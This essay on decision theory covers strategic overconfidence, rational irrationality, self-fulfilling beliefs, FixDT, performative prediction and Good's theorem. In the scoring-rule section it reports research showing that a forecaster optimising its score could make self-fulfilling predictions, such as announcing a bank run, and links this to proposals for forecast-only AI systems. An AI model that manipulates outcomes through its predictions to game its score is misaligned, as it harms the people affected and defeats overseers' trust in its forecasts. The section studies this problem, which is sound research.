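The two-firm game has α = 12 and b = 1, which is just outside the paper's stated range, but the same calculation works and gives an error of 2.4. The best error is 3 against an accurate rival, 2.25 against a rival whose error is 3, and about 2.44 against a rival whose error is 2.25, so the population moves toward 2.4. Each firm then makes 4.8 units and earns $11.52. This is well below the $16 that accurate firms earn against one another, but an accurate newcomer would earn only $10.24 against these optimists and could not spread.

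Optimism can help the group when b is negative, because each side's effort then benefits the other, as in a joint project. With α = 12 and b = −½, the population converges on an error of about 1.09. Each partner works harder because it overrates the return and knows the other overrates it too. Each gets a payoff of 66.6, compared with 64 for accurate partners.

The same three economists generalise the result in *What to maximize if you must* (2007), showing that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting an agent's payoffs, some amount of the distortion benefits the agent. This is because a slight departure from the best act barely lowers the agent's payoff directly, while the other side's response can raise it by much more. In the two-firm game, a visible error of 0.3 costs firm 1 four cents through its own output and gains it 42 cents through its rival's. The theorem covers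 distorted goals as well as distorted beliefs, so it doesn't show that false beliefs have any advantage over spite or altruism.

The evidence from real markets is mixed. *Learning and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests* (2025) cites an estimate that about 40% of chief executives in the Standard & Poor's 1500 index are overconfident, and mentions commitment as one existing explanation. Another possible explanation is that people who overrate themselves may also take more gambles, and the lucky ones get promoted. In *Overconfidence and Market Performance*, Wang, Friedman and Bowen ran a laboratory test of how overconfidence affects profits. Participants saw balls drawn from one of two bags, stated how likely it was that an asset would pay the higher of two amounts, and then traded it. They counted as overconfident if their stated probability was further from 50% than the draws justified.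 Overconfidence raised experienced traders' profits in some settings where everyone knew how good the available information was, but lowered them in the setting the experimenters considered most realistic, where traders did not know how good other people's information was. The experiment does not isolate what happens when rivals notice the overconfidence, so it is only an indirect test of the commitment explanation.

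### When beliefs are hard to see

If nobody can see what anyone else believes, a false belief gives a firm no advantage, because a rival's output cannot depend on it. Firms with accurate beliefs make the best response to whatever output they face. Several groups of economists, including Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), have shown that maximising one's real payoff is stable under these conditions.

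Between the extremes, Heifetz and his co-authors let individuals see each other's type in only some encounters. Applied to the two firms, their formula gives these results:

| Share of encounters in which beliefs are visible | Error that takes over | Each firm earns |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.40 | $11.52 |
| 50% | 1.26 | $13.96 |
| 10% | 0.26 | $15.63 |
| 0% | 0 | $16.00 |

Some error survives whenever there is any chance that others will see it. But the firms do better the less likely they are to see each other's beliefs, because in this game visibility mainly encourages them to overproduce. The errors in the middle column also take over if beliefs are always visible but the firms sometimes act without a rival. If they do so in half their encounters, the population converges on the same error of 1.26.

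These results allow for only one kind of error, misjudging α, and the outcome can change if agents can differ in other ways. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* explains that Dekel and his co-authors found that if preferences are visible and evolution can produce any of them, a stable population has to be efficient. Newcomers can invade an inefficient one with a "secret handshake". Among our optimists, who earn $11.52 each, the invaders would behave like everyone else until they met another invader. The two would then each make 3 units and earn $18. So moderate optimists may take over more because the model includes a limited range of types than because optimism has any general advantage.

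### Schelling's bloodshot eyes and Parfit's robber

Heifetz and his co-authors trace the idea behind these models to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being obviously rational can be a handicap in a conflict. He imagined a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. The man is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because a householder who thinks he is rational will expect him to walk away rather than stab himself for $10. Schelling noticed that ignorance can give similar protection, since a threat won't work on someone who is known not to have heard it.

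The man only has to look irrational, so an agent might be able to keep accurate beliefs and fake the irrationality. If faking carried no penalty, everybody would do it and nobody would take any notice. Heifetz and his co-authors therefore assume that it carries one, as it might if people had to suppress a blush to lie well. They let each individual display a different degree of optimism from the one it has, with a penalty of c times the square of the difference. In the two-firm game with c = 1, the population converges on a real error of about 1.96 and a displayed error of about 2.45. Everyone exaggerates, but some real error remains as long as faking is penalized.

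Derek Parfit took Schelling's idea further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open his safe, threatening to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. Giving up the gold inside might not help, because the robber could still kill the family to stop them identifying him. The man drinks a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. Soon he is reeling about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and so would like him to kill them. Threats and torture no longer affect the man, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. The robber also has less reason to fear him as a witness.

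Parfit thinks that taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory, even though the man acts irrationally under its influence. He calls this rational irrationality. The man might hurt his children himself, but that risk is small compared with the danger from the robber. A man with a firm policy of never giving in to threats would not need the drug if the robber could see that he meant it. But he has only a few minutes to convince a stranger, and the drug makes his condition obvious at once.

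### Is it rational to act on a useful disposition?

The philosopher David Gauthier drew a stronger conclusion in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In his view, a disposition is rational if having it makes the agent's life go at least as well as any alternative would, and acts that express a rational disposition are also rational. His main example is the "constrained maximiser", who cooperates with people he expects to cooperate in return, even when he could gain by cheating them. The constrained maximiser has no false beliefs, and he does better than a cheat because others can tell what he is like and are willing to deal with him. For example, a driver gives a stranded traveller a lift because she can see that he will pay on arrival.

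Gauthier did not assume that people can read each other perfectly. He called them "translucent", meaning that others judge them correctly more often than chance would allow, and he worked out how reliable these judgements must be. The two firms can illustrate his calculation. Let a constrained firm make 3 units when it takes its rival for another constrained firm, and 4 otherwise. Two constrained firms that recognise each other earn $18 each. An ordinary firm that fools a constrained one makes 4.5 units and earns $20.25, leaving its victim with $13.50. In all other cases both firms earn $16. If r is the share of constrained firms, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and s the chance that an ordinary firm fools a constrained one, the average earnings are:

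- constrained firm: 16 + 2rp − 2.5(1 − r)s
- ordinary firm: 16 + 4.25rs

When half the firms are constrained, constrained firms do better than unconstrained ones if p is more than about 3.4 times s. When only a tenth are constrained, p has to be more than 13 times s. So the disposition helps a firm only if others can see it fairly clearly, and it is hardest to establish where it is rare.

Parfit accepted that such dispositions can be worth having but denied that this makes acting on them rational. He described two people on a desert island who can each see the other's dispositions. One has a bomb and has made himself someone who always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work for him. The other escapes by making himself someone who always ignores threats. Then the bomb's owner has a lapse and threatens him anyway. If the other man ignores the threat, they will both die.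 On Gauthier's principle, ignoring it is rational, because doing so expresses a disposition that was worth acquiring. Parfit thought it plainly irrational. Adopting the disposition was a good gamble, but acting on it now will kill the man and bring him no benefit.

Parfit's case is persuasive, and the robber example also counts against Gauthier. If acts are rational because they come from useful dispositions, the drugged man is rational when he asks for more torture. A defender of Gauthier could say that the principle doesn't apply to the drugged man because he is no longer deliberating. But that defense doesn't cover the islander, who knows exactly what he is doing.

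Gauthier later changed his position. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than having had no such plan. Making 6 units passes this test when the rival has retreated, because the firm earns $18 instead of the $16 it would have earned without the plan. It fails when the rival has stayed at 4, because the firm would then earn $12. The islander's refusal also fails. But the new test weakens the commitment it is meant to justify. Suppose firm 1 can see firm 2's output before producing its own, and firm 2 knows that firm 1 will go back to 4 units if firm 2 stays at 4. Firm 2 then has no reason to retreat, since it earns $16 by making 4 units and would earn $9 by retreating.

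## Beliefs that change the facts they are about

Firm 1 gained from its optimism because firm 2 noticed it and cut its own output. Some beliefs affect the world without any response from a rival. A speaker who expects to forget what she was saying is more likely to forget it, and a patient who expects a pill to work may get better for that reason alone. The agent then has to form a belief about something that depends on that belief, and there may be several beliefs that would be true if the agent held them, or none.

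### When confidence affects success

Let p be an agent's credence in an event, and let f(p) be the event's chance when the agent has that credence. A fixed point is a credence for which f(p) = p, so it is still accurate after it has affected the chance.

Reaber, in *Rational Feedback*, argues that an agent who knows both f and its own credence can be rational only at a fixed point. Suppose its credence is 0.9 and f(0.9) is 0.74. The agent can work out that the chance is 0.74, yet its credence remains 0.9. This violates what David Lewis called the Principal Principle. Roughly, someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no inside information about how it will turn out, should have a credence equal to that chance.

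In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a simple case, which she called Leap. Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, working up the courage to jump. If he jumps with credence p that he will get across, his chance of getting across is exactly p. So f(p) = p, and every credence is a fixed point. Whether Bob is certain of success or certain of failure, he will be right. If getting across is worth $1,000 to him, he gains $500 more on average by being certain of success than by having a credence of 0.5, and his credence matches the chance in both cases.

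Now suppose the width of the chasm matters as well as Bob's nerve, so that f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. The only fixed point is 0.5. If Bob were certain of success, his chance would rise to 0.8, which is worth another $300, but his credence would then be too high by 0.2. If he has to jump anyway, no policy about what to do can earn him the $300, because the gain comes from his confidence and not from his act. He would need some other way to get the same effect, which might be a sedative if confidence works by steadying his legs.

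Certainty could also cost him money elsewhere. Someone could charge him almost $1,000 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if he gets across, when it is worth only $800. He would lose about $200 of his gain on one ticket, and a second would leave him worse off than an accurate jumper. The error could even make him jump when he should stay where he is. If a fall would cost him $5,000 and his chance of getting across is 0.8, he loses $200 on average by jumping, but he will jump if he is certain of success.

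In the third case, the event is certain to happen if p is below 0.5 and certain not to happen otherwise. In Reaber's example, someone is about to ask a classmate, Laila, on a date. She can tell what he expects, and will say yes only if he doesn't expect her to. Whatever credence he has, he can work out that it is wrong.

| Chance of the event at credence p | Accurate credences | Chance if the credence is accurate | Highest possible chance |
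|---|---|---|---|
| p | all | anything from 0 to 1 | 1, at p = 1 |
| 0.2 + 0.6p | 0.5 only | 0.5 | 0.8, at p = 1 |
| 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | none | – | 1, at any p below 0.5 |

The third case depends on a jump in f. Herbert Simon pointed out in a 1954 paper on election forecasts that a continuous f always has a fixed point. Its graph starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1, so it has to meet the diagonal somewhere. Suppose Laila's chance of saying yes falls steadily from 1 to 0 as her classmate's credence rises from 0.49 to 0.51. A credence of 0.5 is then accurate, but even a slight change, to 0.501, would lower her chance of saying yes to 0.45.

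Reaber thinks cases with no rational answer arise only for idealised agents, partly because real people cannot read one another's credences precisely enough to respond to an exact threshold. He is less sure about a guessing game that needs no mind reading. Someone will ask the agent to guess whether its credence in an event was above 0.5 at some earlier moment. If it answers "not above", the chance of the event becomes 0.9, and if it answers "above", the chance becomes 0.1. An agent that intends to answer truthfully can foresee that settling on a low credence will lead it to give the answer that makes the event likely, and that settling on a high one will lead it to give the answer that makes the event unlikely. Its only hope of avoiding this mismatch is to start near 0.5 and move to 0.9 or 0.1 when it answers, but it is hard to say what could justify starting there.

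Reaber rejects the view that an agent with no fixed point should simply get as close to accuracy as it can, partly because there may be no closest credence. If f(0) is 0.5 and f(p) is p/2 everywhere else, the agent can always reduce its error by moving from one positive credence to a smaller one, but at 0 the error is 0.5. He also thinks that knowingly disagreeing with the chance makes no more sense when the gap is small than when it is large.

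### Death in Damascus

A belief about one's own choice can undermine itself in the same way. Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought an old story with this structure into decision theory in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death will go to the city listed in his appointment book, which is based on a forecast of where the man will be. The man can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo, and he will survive only if Death goes to the other city.

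Suppose the forecast is 99% accurate for either city and survival is worth $1,000,000. Let q be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death will be there is 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q), or 0.01 + 0.98q. CDT holds that figure fixed when it compares the two cities:

- going to Aleppo: (0.99 − 0.98q) × $1,000,000
- staying in Damascus: (0.01 + 0.98q) × $1,000,000

If he is sure that he will go to Aleppo, going is worth $10,000 and staying is worth $990,000, so he should stay. If he is sure that he will stay, the values are reversed and he should go. Going looks better exactly when q, his credence that he will go, is below 0.5. Suppose he always does what looks better, and stays when the two are equal. Then "I will go to Aleppo" is true when q is below 0.5 and false otherwise, just like Laila's answer.

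Neither choice is ratifiable under CDT, since being sure of either city makes the other look better. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability, the test that Dorothea's policies had to pass in the twin problem, to deal with choices of this kind. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing is not, because CDT favours taking both boxes whatever the agent expects to do. (Some reinforcement learners can settle only on ratifiable policies, if they settle at all.)

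The man could keep shifting his credence towards whichever city looks better and recalculating. He would end at q = 0.5, where CDT values both cities at $500,000. If he then tosses a coin that Death cannot foresee, he survives half the time. If Death can foresee the toss, he survives one time in a hundred, and his expected payoff is $10,000, a fiftieth of the CDT figure. EDT values each city at $10,000 from the start, so he doesn't need to recalculate, but it gives him no reason to prefer either.

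A false belief could save the man if Death's book instead recorded where he expects to be. He would live if he sincerely expected to stay in Damascus but ended up in Aleppo. If he correctly expected to be in a particular city, he would die, and tossing the coin would save him only half the time.

### Believing the best fixed point

When there are several fixed points, an agent can have an accurate credence at any of them, so it seems reasonable to prefer the one with the best consequences. Alex Mennen's online post *When wishful thinking works* proposes this rule and credits it to Scott Garrabrant. Mennen's example is a placebo that works even on people who know what it is, provided they believe it will work. A patient given one may as well believe in it, since she will then be right and get better. Another post, *On decision-prediction fixed points*, extends the advice to self-confidence.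 People who believe they can improve put in the effort and do improve, while those who believe the opposite give up, so both groups are right.

Abram Demski has developed the idea with Garrabrant and others under the name fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT. Instead of starting with a set of credences, as an ordinary Bayesian agent does, a FixDT agent starts with a function that maps each set of credences it might adopt to the credences that would then be accurate. The agent must adopt a fixed point of this function, which is a set of credences that would be accurate if adopted. If there are several, it must choose the one with the highest expected utility.

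Even ordinary actions can fit into this scheme. Suppose a robot's motor turns on if the robot is confident that the motor will run, and otherwise stays off. "The motor will run" and "the motor will not run" are both self-fulfilling beliefs, and the robot controls the motor by adopting the one with the better result. It doesn't need a separate list of things it can do, because its actions are the parts of the world that respond to its credences.

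Under FixDT, Bob should be certain in Leap that he will get across. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the only credence FixDT allows him is 0.5, so he forgoes the extra 0.3 in his chance of success and the $300 that goes with it. FixDT allows no credence at all for Laila's classmate, which is why Demski suggests requiring the function to be continuous.

Mennen argues that Bob shouldn't simply choose the credence with the best consequences, accurate or not. Bob would be choosing certainty because it leads to a chance of 0.8, and his reliance on that figure shows that he really believes 0.8. But if his credence is really 0.8, his chance is only 0.68. If he adjusts to that, it falls to 0.608, and so on down to 0.5. This is a numerical version of the doublethink objection, and it has the same limits. It shows that Bob cannot knowingly reason his way to the $300, but a coach who lied to him about the width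 of the chasm could still get it for him.

FixDT also faces a problem about learning. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast, and if it gives a run a probability of p, the actual chance is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

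The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. An editor who knew this and wanted to protect the bank would print 0.1. But if the newspaper has always printed 0.9, runs will have followed nine times in ten. Its record will look perfect, and the editor will have no evidence that 0.1 would have been just as accurate. The one-boxer with the causal mistake is in a similar position, because its experience always fits what it believes.

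Correcting errors does not necessarily help. If the newspaper prints 0.65, the chance of a run is about 0.66, so it raises its next forecast, and keeps raising it until it reaches 0.9. If it starts at 0.55, its forecasts fall to 0.1. Small corrections therefore lead towards 0.1 and 0.9 and away from 0.6. Demski thinks that agents can probably learn the fixed points that corrections lead towards but not those they lead away from, even when one of the latter is best for the agent.

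The newspaper could try to calm depositors by publishing forecasts below its real estimates, but once readers noticed, they would add the difference back. Other people can't correct a private credence as easily, but someone who knows he has adjusted his own has the same problem, because he can undo the adjustment himself.

### Does the evidence leave the agent free?

FixDT assumes that an agent may choose between accurate credences by their consequences. Many philosophers would object that a belief should be based on evidence, and that nothing Bob knows favours success over failure.

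Conditionalisation does not settle how confident Bob should be. Under this rule, when he learns how the chasm works, he should adopt his earlier credence in success given that information. But the information is that his chance of success will equal his credence, so his earlier conditional credence could only have been a guess about how confident he would turn out to be. If he expected to lose his nerve, the rule requires him to lose it. Reaber concludes that conditionalisation may correctly describe a rational change of belief in such a case, but that the agent cannot use it to decide which change to make.

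The philosopher David Velleman holds that people are free to adopt a belief if they know that holding it will make it true. His critics reply that a rational belief must be based on evidence for it. Reaber leans towards Velleman for two reasons, while admitting that neither is decisive. First, an agent that is not yet at a fixed point will be irrational unless it moves to one, so it would be odd if rationality forbade the move. Second, it is unclear what purpose the prohibition would serve. It could not serve truth, accuracy or reliability, because the agent's belief will match the chance at whichever fixed point the agent moves to.

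He makes the freedom look less strange with a story about the king of Mars, who has captured you and made you his adviser. Every morning you read a prisoner's file. The king finds out your credence that the prisoner will be executed, and has him executed with that probability. At first you might be unable to make your credences match what you want, but after many days you might come to think of yourself as simply deciding each prisoner's fate. Similarly, when you decide to press 7 on a remote control, you come to believe that you will be watching channel seven. Nobody thinks that belief is irrational, although here an intention to press the button comes between the choice and the belief.

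The comparison is persuasive for someone who has learned to control what he believes, but less so for someone who is simply uncertain. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, imagines learning that the chance of an event will differ by 0.5 from whatever credence you adopt in it, unless you adopt 0.79, in which case the chance will be 0.79 too. She sees no reason to think that your evidence supports the event to degree 0.79. Reaber's argument implies that 0.79 is nevertheless the only rational credence if you know your own credence.

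Both of them have a point. If you held any other credence, you could see that it was wrong. But that only describes what happens after you adopt a credence, and it gives you no evidence beforehand that the event is likely. So a credence can match the chance without having been supported by the evidence, and can then count as false by one standard but not the other. Bob's certainty in Leap matches the chance, but whether the evidence supported it is open to dispute.

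### Paying for accurate forecasts

Suppose a forecaster wants only to be accurate and doesn't care whether Bob lives or banks fail. We might expect her to report a fixed point whenever there is one. The usual way to encourage accuracy is a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports what she believes. A well-known rule, based on squared error, sets the penalty for a forecast of p at (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. If the chance is 0.7 whatever she says, her expected penalty is lowest when she says 0.7.

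That reasoning assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and John McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) showed that when the forecast does affect the event, proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their predictions. Chan also constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this problem in a model that includes audits.

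The problem is easy to see if the expected penalty is split into two parts:

(p − f(p))² + f(p) × (1 − f(p))

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the chance. The second measures how uncertain the event is and is largest when the chance is 0.5. A forecaster who can influence the event may accept a forecast further from the chance to make the event less uncertain.

With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the accurate forecast of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25. A forecast of 1 raises the event's chance to 0.8. That forecast is off by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the penalty, but the part due to the event's uncertainty falls to 0.16, so the total is only 0.20. A forecast of 0 does equally well. The only accurate forecast, 0.5, has the highest expected penalty of any.

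The error is smaller when the forecast has less influence on the outcome. If f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p, the fixed point is 0.7, but the best-scoring forecast is about 0.767, which makes the actual chance about 0.713. With the squared-error rule and two outcomes, the forecast can be wrong by at most half the slope of f. Oesterheld and colleagues found in simulations that the error reaches this limit for slopes up to 0.5 when the fixed point is in the least favourable place.

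They also prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is some f with no other fixed point for which an inaccurate forecast scores better than the accurate one. Changing the scoring rule therefore does not remove the problem. If f is a smooth function drawn at random from a suitably varied collection, then almost surely no forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is both accurate and best-scoring. In 948 randomly generated problems with five possible outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. These were toy problems, so the figure is little guide to how large the errors would be in practice.

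In the bank example, accurate forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected penalty of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain raises its chance to 0.946 and lowers the expected penalty to 0.054, the lowest possible. A forecaster who wanted only a good score would therefore make that announcement and help bring down the bank. This concerns Oesterheld and colleagues partly because some researchers have proposed building AI systems that only make forecasts, hoping these would be safer than systems that pursue goals.

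With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, scoring rules can keep the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired. But the stakes become very uneven. Such a rule might have to pay an expert millions of dollars for precision near two-thirds and a few cents for precision near a half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this, and the error that any rule must allow grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence when that influence is small.

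Another solution is to have the forecaster ignore its own influence when it chooses a forecast. It makes a forecast, the chance changes in response, and it then chooses the next forecast as though the chance will stay the same. Starting from 1 in Bob's second case, the forecasts go 1, 0.8, 0.68, 0.608 and eventually approach 0.5. The forecasts become accurate, but Bob's chance of getting across falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one the process reaches, regardless of how they score.

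### The child on the grass

Some philosophers think accuracy is the fundamental good for beliefs, and that rules such as conditionalisation are rational because they promote it. Greaves devised a case called Imps as an objection to this view, and Konek and Levinstein try to answer it in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. Emily is walking through a garden, and a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − 0.5x chance of coming out to play.

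If Emily believes what she sees, x is 1 and she has no error about the first child. Each of the other ten then has an even chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is 0.5, which gives an expected squared error of 0.25 per child, or 2.5 in total. If she manages to be certain that there is no child in front of her, her squared error about that child is 1. But the other ten are then sure to come out, and she can be certain of that with no error, so her total is 1 instead of 2.5.

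For any x, her lowest expected total is 1 + 3x − 1.5x². This total keeps falling as x goes from 1 to 0, so even partial denial helps. With four children in the summerhouse, the total is 1 whatever Emily believes about the first child. With fewer than four, she does best to believe what she sees. Other measures of accuracy give different thresholds, but Konek and Levinstein note that a similar bribe exists for any of them.

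Unlike Bob's belief, Emily's false belief has no effect on whether it is true, since the child is there whatever she thinks. She is trading an error about one thing for certainty about ten others, for the sake of accuracy rather than money. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, she should accept this trade if she cares only about accuracy, because her belief causes the children to come out. Yet almost anyone would say it is irrational to deny the existence of a child one can plainly see.

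### Adopting a belief and having one

Konek and Levinstein answer that adopting a belief is an act, to be judged separately from the state of having it. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes butter when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her notes. Acts are good if they make the world fit what we want, and beliefs are good if they fit the world. Even if God's belief that there is light caused there to be light, the belief would be good because it was true, not because it had that effect.

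Taking the bribe is therefore the best act for someone who wants accuracy, but it leaves Emily in an irrational state. Once she has taken it, eleven children are on the grass, and a credence of 1 that each is there would be perfectly accurate. Her actual credences have an error of 1. If she adopted the more accurate ones, however, each of the ten would again have only an even chance of coming out, and her expected error would rise to 5. Her case is close to what Parfit called rational irrationality.

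Konek and Levinstein judge a state by its fit using the credences the agent already has, and they ignore any effect the new state would have. Suppose Emily begins with a credence of 1 in the first child and 0.5 in each of the other ten. By those credences, the expected error is 2.5 for her present state and 6 for the state she would be in after the bribe (1 for the first child plus 0.5 for each of the ten). The bribe therefore looks like a bad deal, which is the result they want.

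Carr objects to calling a figure like this expected accuracy. Emily knows that her error would be 1 if she took the bribe, so she should not expect an error of 6. The calculation includes possibilities in which the children stay indoors, which cannot happen if she is in the state being evaluated. The two ways of calculating agree when beliefs don't affect the facts, which may be why philosophers used this one for years without noticing that it differed from ordinary expected utility.

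Carr agrees that a rational person should not take the bribe. She thinks we should keep the rule that ignores the effects of belief, but give up the claim that following it gets us closer to the truth. In her main example, which has the same structure as Bob's leap, your chance of managing a handstand equals your credence that you will. Suppose conditionalisation gives you a credence of 0.5. Your expected squared error is then 0.25, and you could reduce it to zero by becoming certain that you will succeed or certain that you will fail. If accuracy is the aim, those are the only acceptable credences, and Greaves accepts that result for self-fulfilling beliefs.

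Carr gives three reasons for thinking that the evidence allows a confidence of 0.5. You might know from experience, or from a brain scan, that you tend to remain uncertain in situations like this. What your teacher has told you about the handstand also supports success and failure equally. And it would be strange if the same evidence supported complete confidence in success and complete confidence in failure, but nothing in between.

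The conflict can extend to the laws of probability. In a variant that Carr takes from Michael Caie, you will manage the handstand exactly when your credence in managing it is 0.5 or less. The most accurate combination is a credence of 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, with a total squared error of 0.25. If your credences must sum to 1, the best you can do is 0.5 in each, with a total squared error of 0.5. Caie concludes that rational credences sometimes need not sum to 1. Carr takes the result as a reason to doubt that rationality consists in pursuing accuracy.

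Carr's objection seems right about what the calculation measures. Konek and Levinstein can still say that beliefs are meant to fit the world, but they cannot justify Emily's refusal by saying that it will make her beliefs more accurate. Their test also gives little help with the handstand, because a credence of 0.5 is best when judged by a credence of 0.5, and 0.9 is best when judged by 0.9.

"Truth-seeking" can therefore mean two things. An agent that follows its evidence keeps believing that the child is there and accepts the larger total error. An agent that treats accuracy as a goal denies that the child is there, and might tell depositors that their bank is certain to fail. Only the first is truth-seeking in the sense used for the agents in Newcomb's problem. The second does not reliably do better either. In Bob's second case, his chance of getting across is 0.8 if he is certain he will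 make it and 0.2 if he is certain he will fall. His expected squared error is 0.20 either way, so if he cared only about accuracy he would have no reason to prefer one belief to the other.

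## When learning the truth lowers the expected payoff

An agent that follows its evidence still has to decide how much to gather. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that an agent that maximises expected utility can never expect to lose by gathering free evidence. The proof's assumptions hold in most of life, but they often fail in problems with predictors and rivals, and then an agent can do better by staying ignorant.

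### Good's theorem

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2. A gambler who thinks each horse is equally likely to win would lose 50 cents on average by betting, so she doesn't bet. But suppose she can first hear an accurate weather report, with rain and sunshine equally likely. Horse A has a ¾ chance of winning in rain, and horse B has a ¾ chance in sunshine. Whichever report she hears, she can place a bet worth 25 cents on average.

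The general proof compares two sums. Let e stand for a possible observation and EU(A | e) for the expected utility of act A once the agent has made that observation. An agent that chooses without looking has to pick a single act for every case, so the most it can expect is

max over A of [ Σ P(e) × EU(A | e) ]

An agent that looks can pick the best act for each observation, so it expects

Σ P(e) × [ max over A of EU(A | e) ]

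For each observation, the best act given that observation is at least as good as the act the agent would have chosen without looking. The expected payoffs with and without looking weight the observations by the same probabilities, so looking can't lower the expected payoff. The two payoffs are equal only if some act is best whatever the agent sees.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. Suppose a government wants to maximise the nation's total income. It can impose one tax scheme on the whole country or give each state the scheme that maximises income there. The total under the second approach must be at least as high as under the first.

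Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of Good's theorem in the 1920s, according to Skyrms in *The Value of Knowledge*. Leonard Savage put the idea informally: "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted by Wheeler in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*). The theorem concerns averages, so a true report can still sometimes lead the gambler to back the wrong horse.

### What the proof takes for granted

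The proof needs four assumptions:

- The agent's acts do not bear on which state of the world is actual.
- The chance of each observation does not depend on how the agent would respond to it.
- Nobody else reacts to the agent's being informed.
- The agent is sure that it will update by conditionalisation and then choose the act with the highest expected utility.

Looking must also be free in the strict sense that it doesn't change the payoffs. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and says he made sure it was dry by lighting it. Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, gives the example of someone who will bet on how much petrol is in a car and starts the engine to read the gauge, which burns some of the petrol. In these cases the agent loses because of what it does to find out. The more interesting failures occur when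 looking disturbs nothing.

### Looking into the box

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem may look into the opaque box before choosing. The predictor knew the agent would have this option, and its predictions of the agent's choice are 99% accurate whether or not the agent looks.

An EDT agent that looks at the contents will take both boxes whatever it sees, just as it would after the friend's tip, because its choice is no longer evidence about what the boxes contain. It can work out beforehand that it will do this and that the predictor will probably have foreseen it.

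| | Chance that the box is full | Payoff if full | Payoff if empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not look, takes one box | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Looks, takes both boxes | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Looking raises the payoff by $1,000 whether the box is full or empty, as Good's argument implies. But it lowers the chance of a full box from 0.99 to 0.01, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. Skyrms uses this case to show that Good's theorem fails under EDT.

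The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that applying the formula anyway makes looking seem better than not looking. An agent that expects to refuse the offer and take one box has a credence of 0.99 that the million is there. If it uses that credence in the second sum, looking seems to be worth $991,000, which is $1,000 more than not looking. This value is wrong because the agent is confident of the million only on the assumption that it won't look.

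A link between acts and states is not enough to make learning the truth lower the expected payoff. Suppose the predictor was equally likely to be careful, and so 99% accurate, or to toss a coin. An EDT agent that doesn't know which she did takes one box and expects $745,000. If it can find out first, it takes one box from the careful predictor, expecting $990,000, and both boxes from the coin-tosser, expecting $501,000. That averages $745,500, so the information is worth $500. The agent's act is still evidence about what is in the box, but the agent's chance of learning that the predictor was careful is ½ however it would respond. If it looks into the box instead, its chance of seeing the million depends on what it would do on seeing it.

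In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent and the agent can't avoid seeing their contents. The predictor puts in the million only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 after seeing the million. EDT and CDT agents would both take both boxes, so they expect $11,000. An agent that would leave the $1,000 when the million is there, and take it when the million is missing, expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent choosing a policy beforehand could choose this one. But an EDT agent can get a similar result only if someone blindfolds it before it sees the boxes and the predictor takes the blindfold into account.

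Skyrms extends this argument to the tickle defence, which holds that an EDT agent that knows its own beliefs and desires will two-box. This self-knowledge is also free information, and an EDT agent may prefer not to have it if it would lead the agent to take both boxes, just as it prefers not to look into the box. A defender of EDT therefore can't assume that the agent will examine its own motives before choosing, so the defence works only if the agent can't avoid knowing them.

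### When CDT avoids information

A CDT agent has no reason to pay to keep the lid closed. It takes both boxes whether or not it looks inside, and looking can't change what is in them, so it is indifferent between looking and not looking, and would look if someone paid it a cent.

Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds generally under CDT, provided that the information is free and tells the agent only which state is actual, without changing its view of what each act would lead to in a given state. CDT evaluates every act with the same credences about states, so the two sums in Good's proof again seem comparable.

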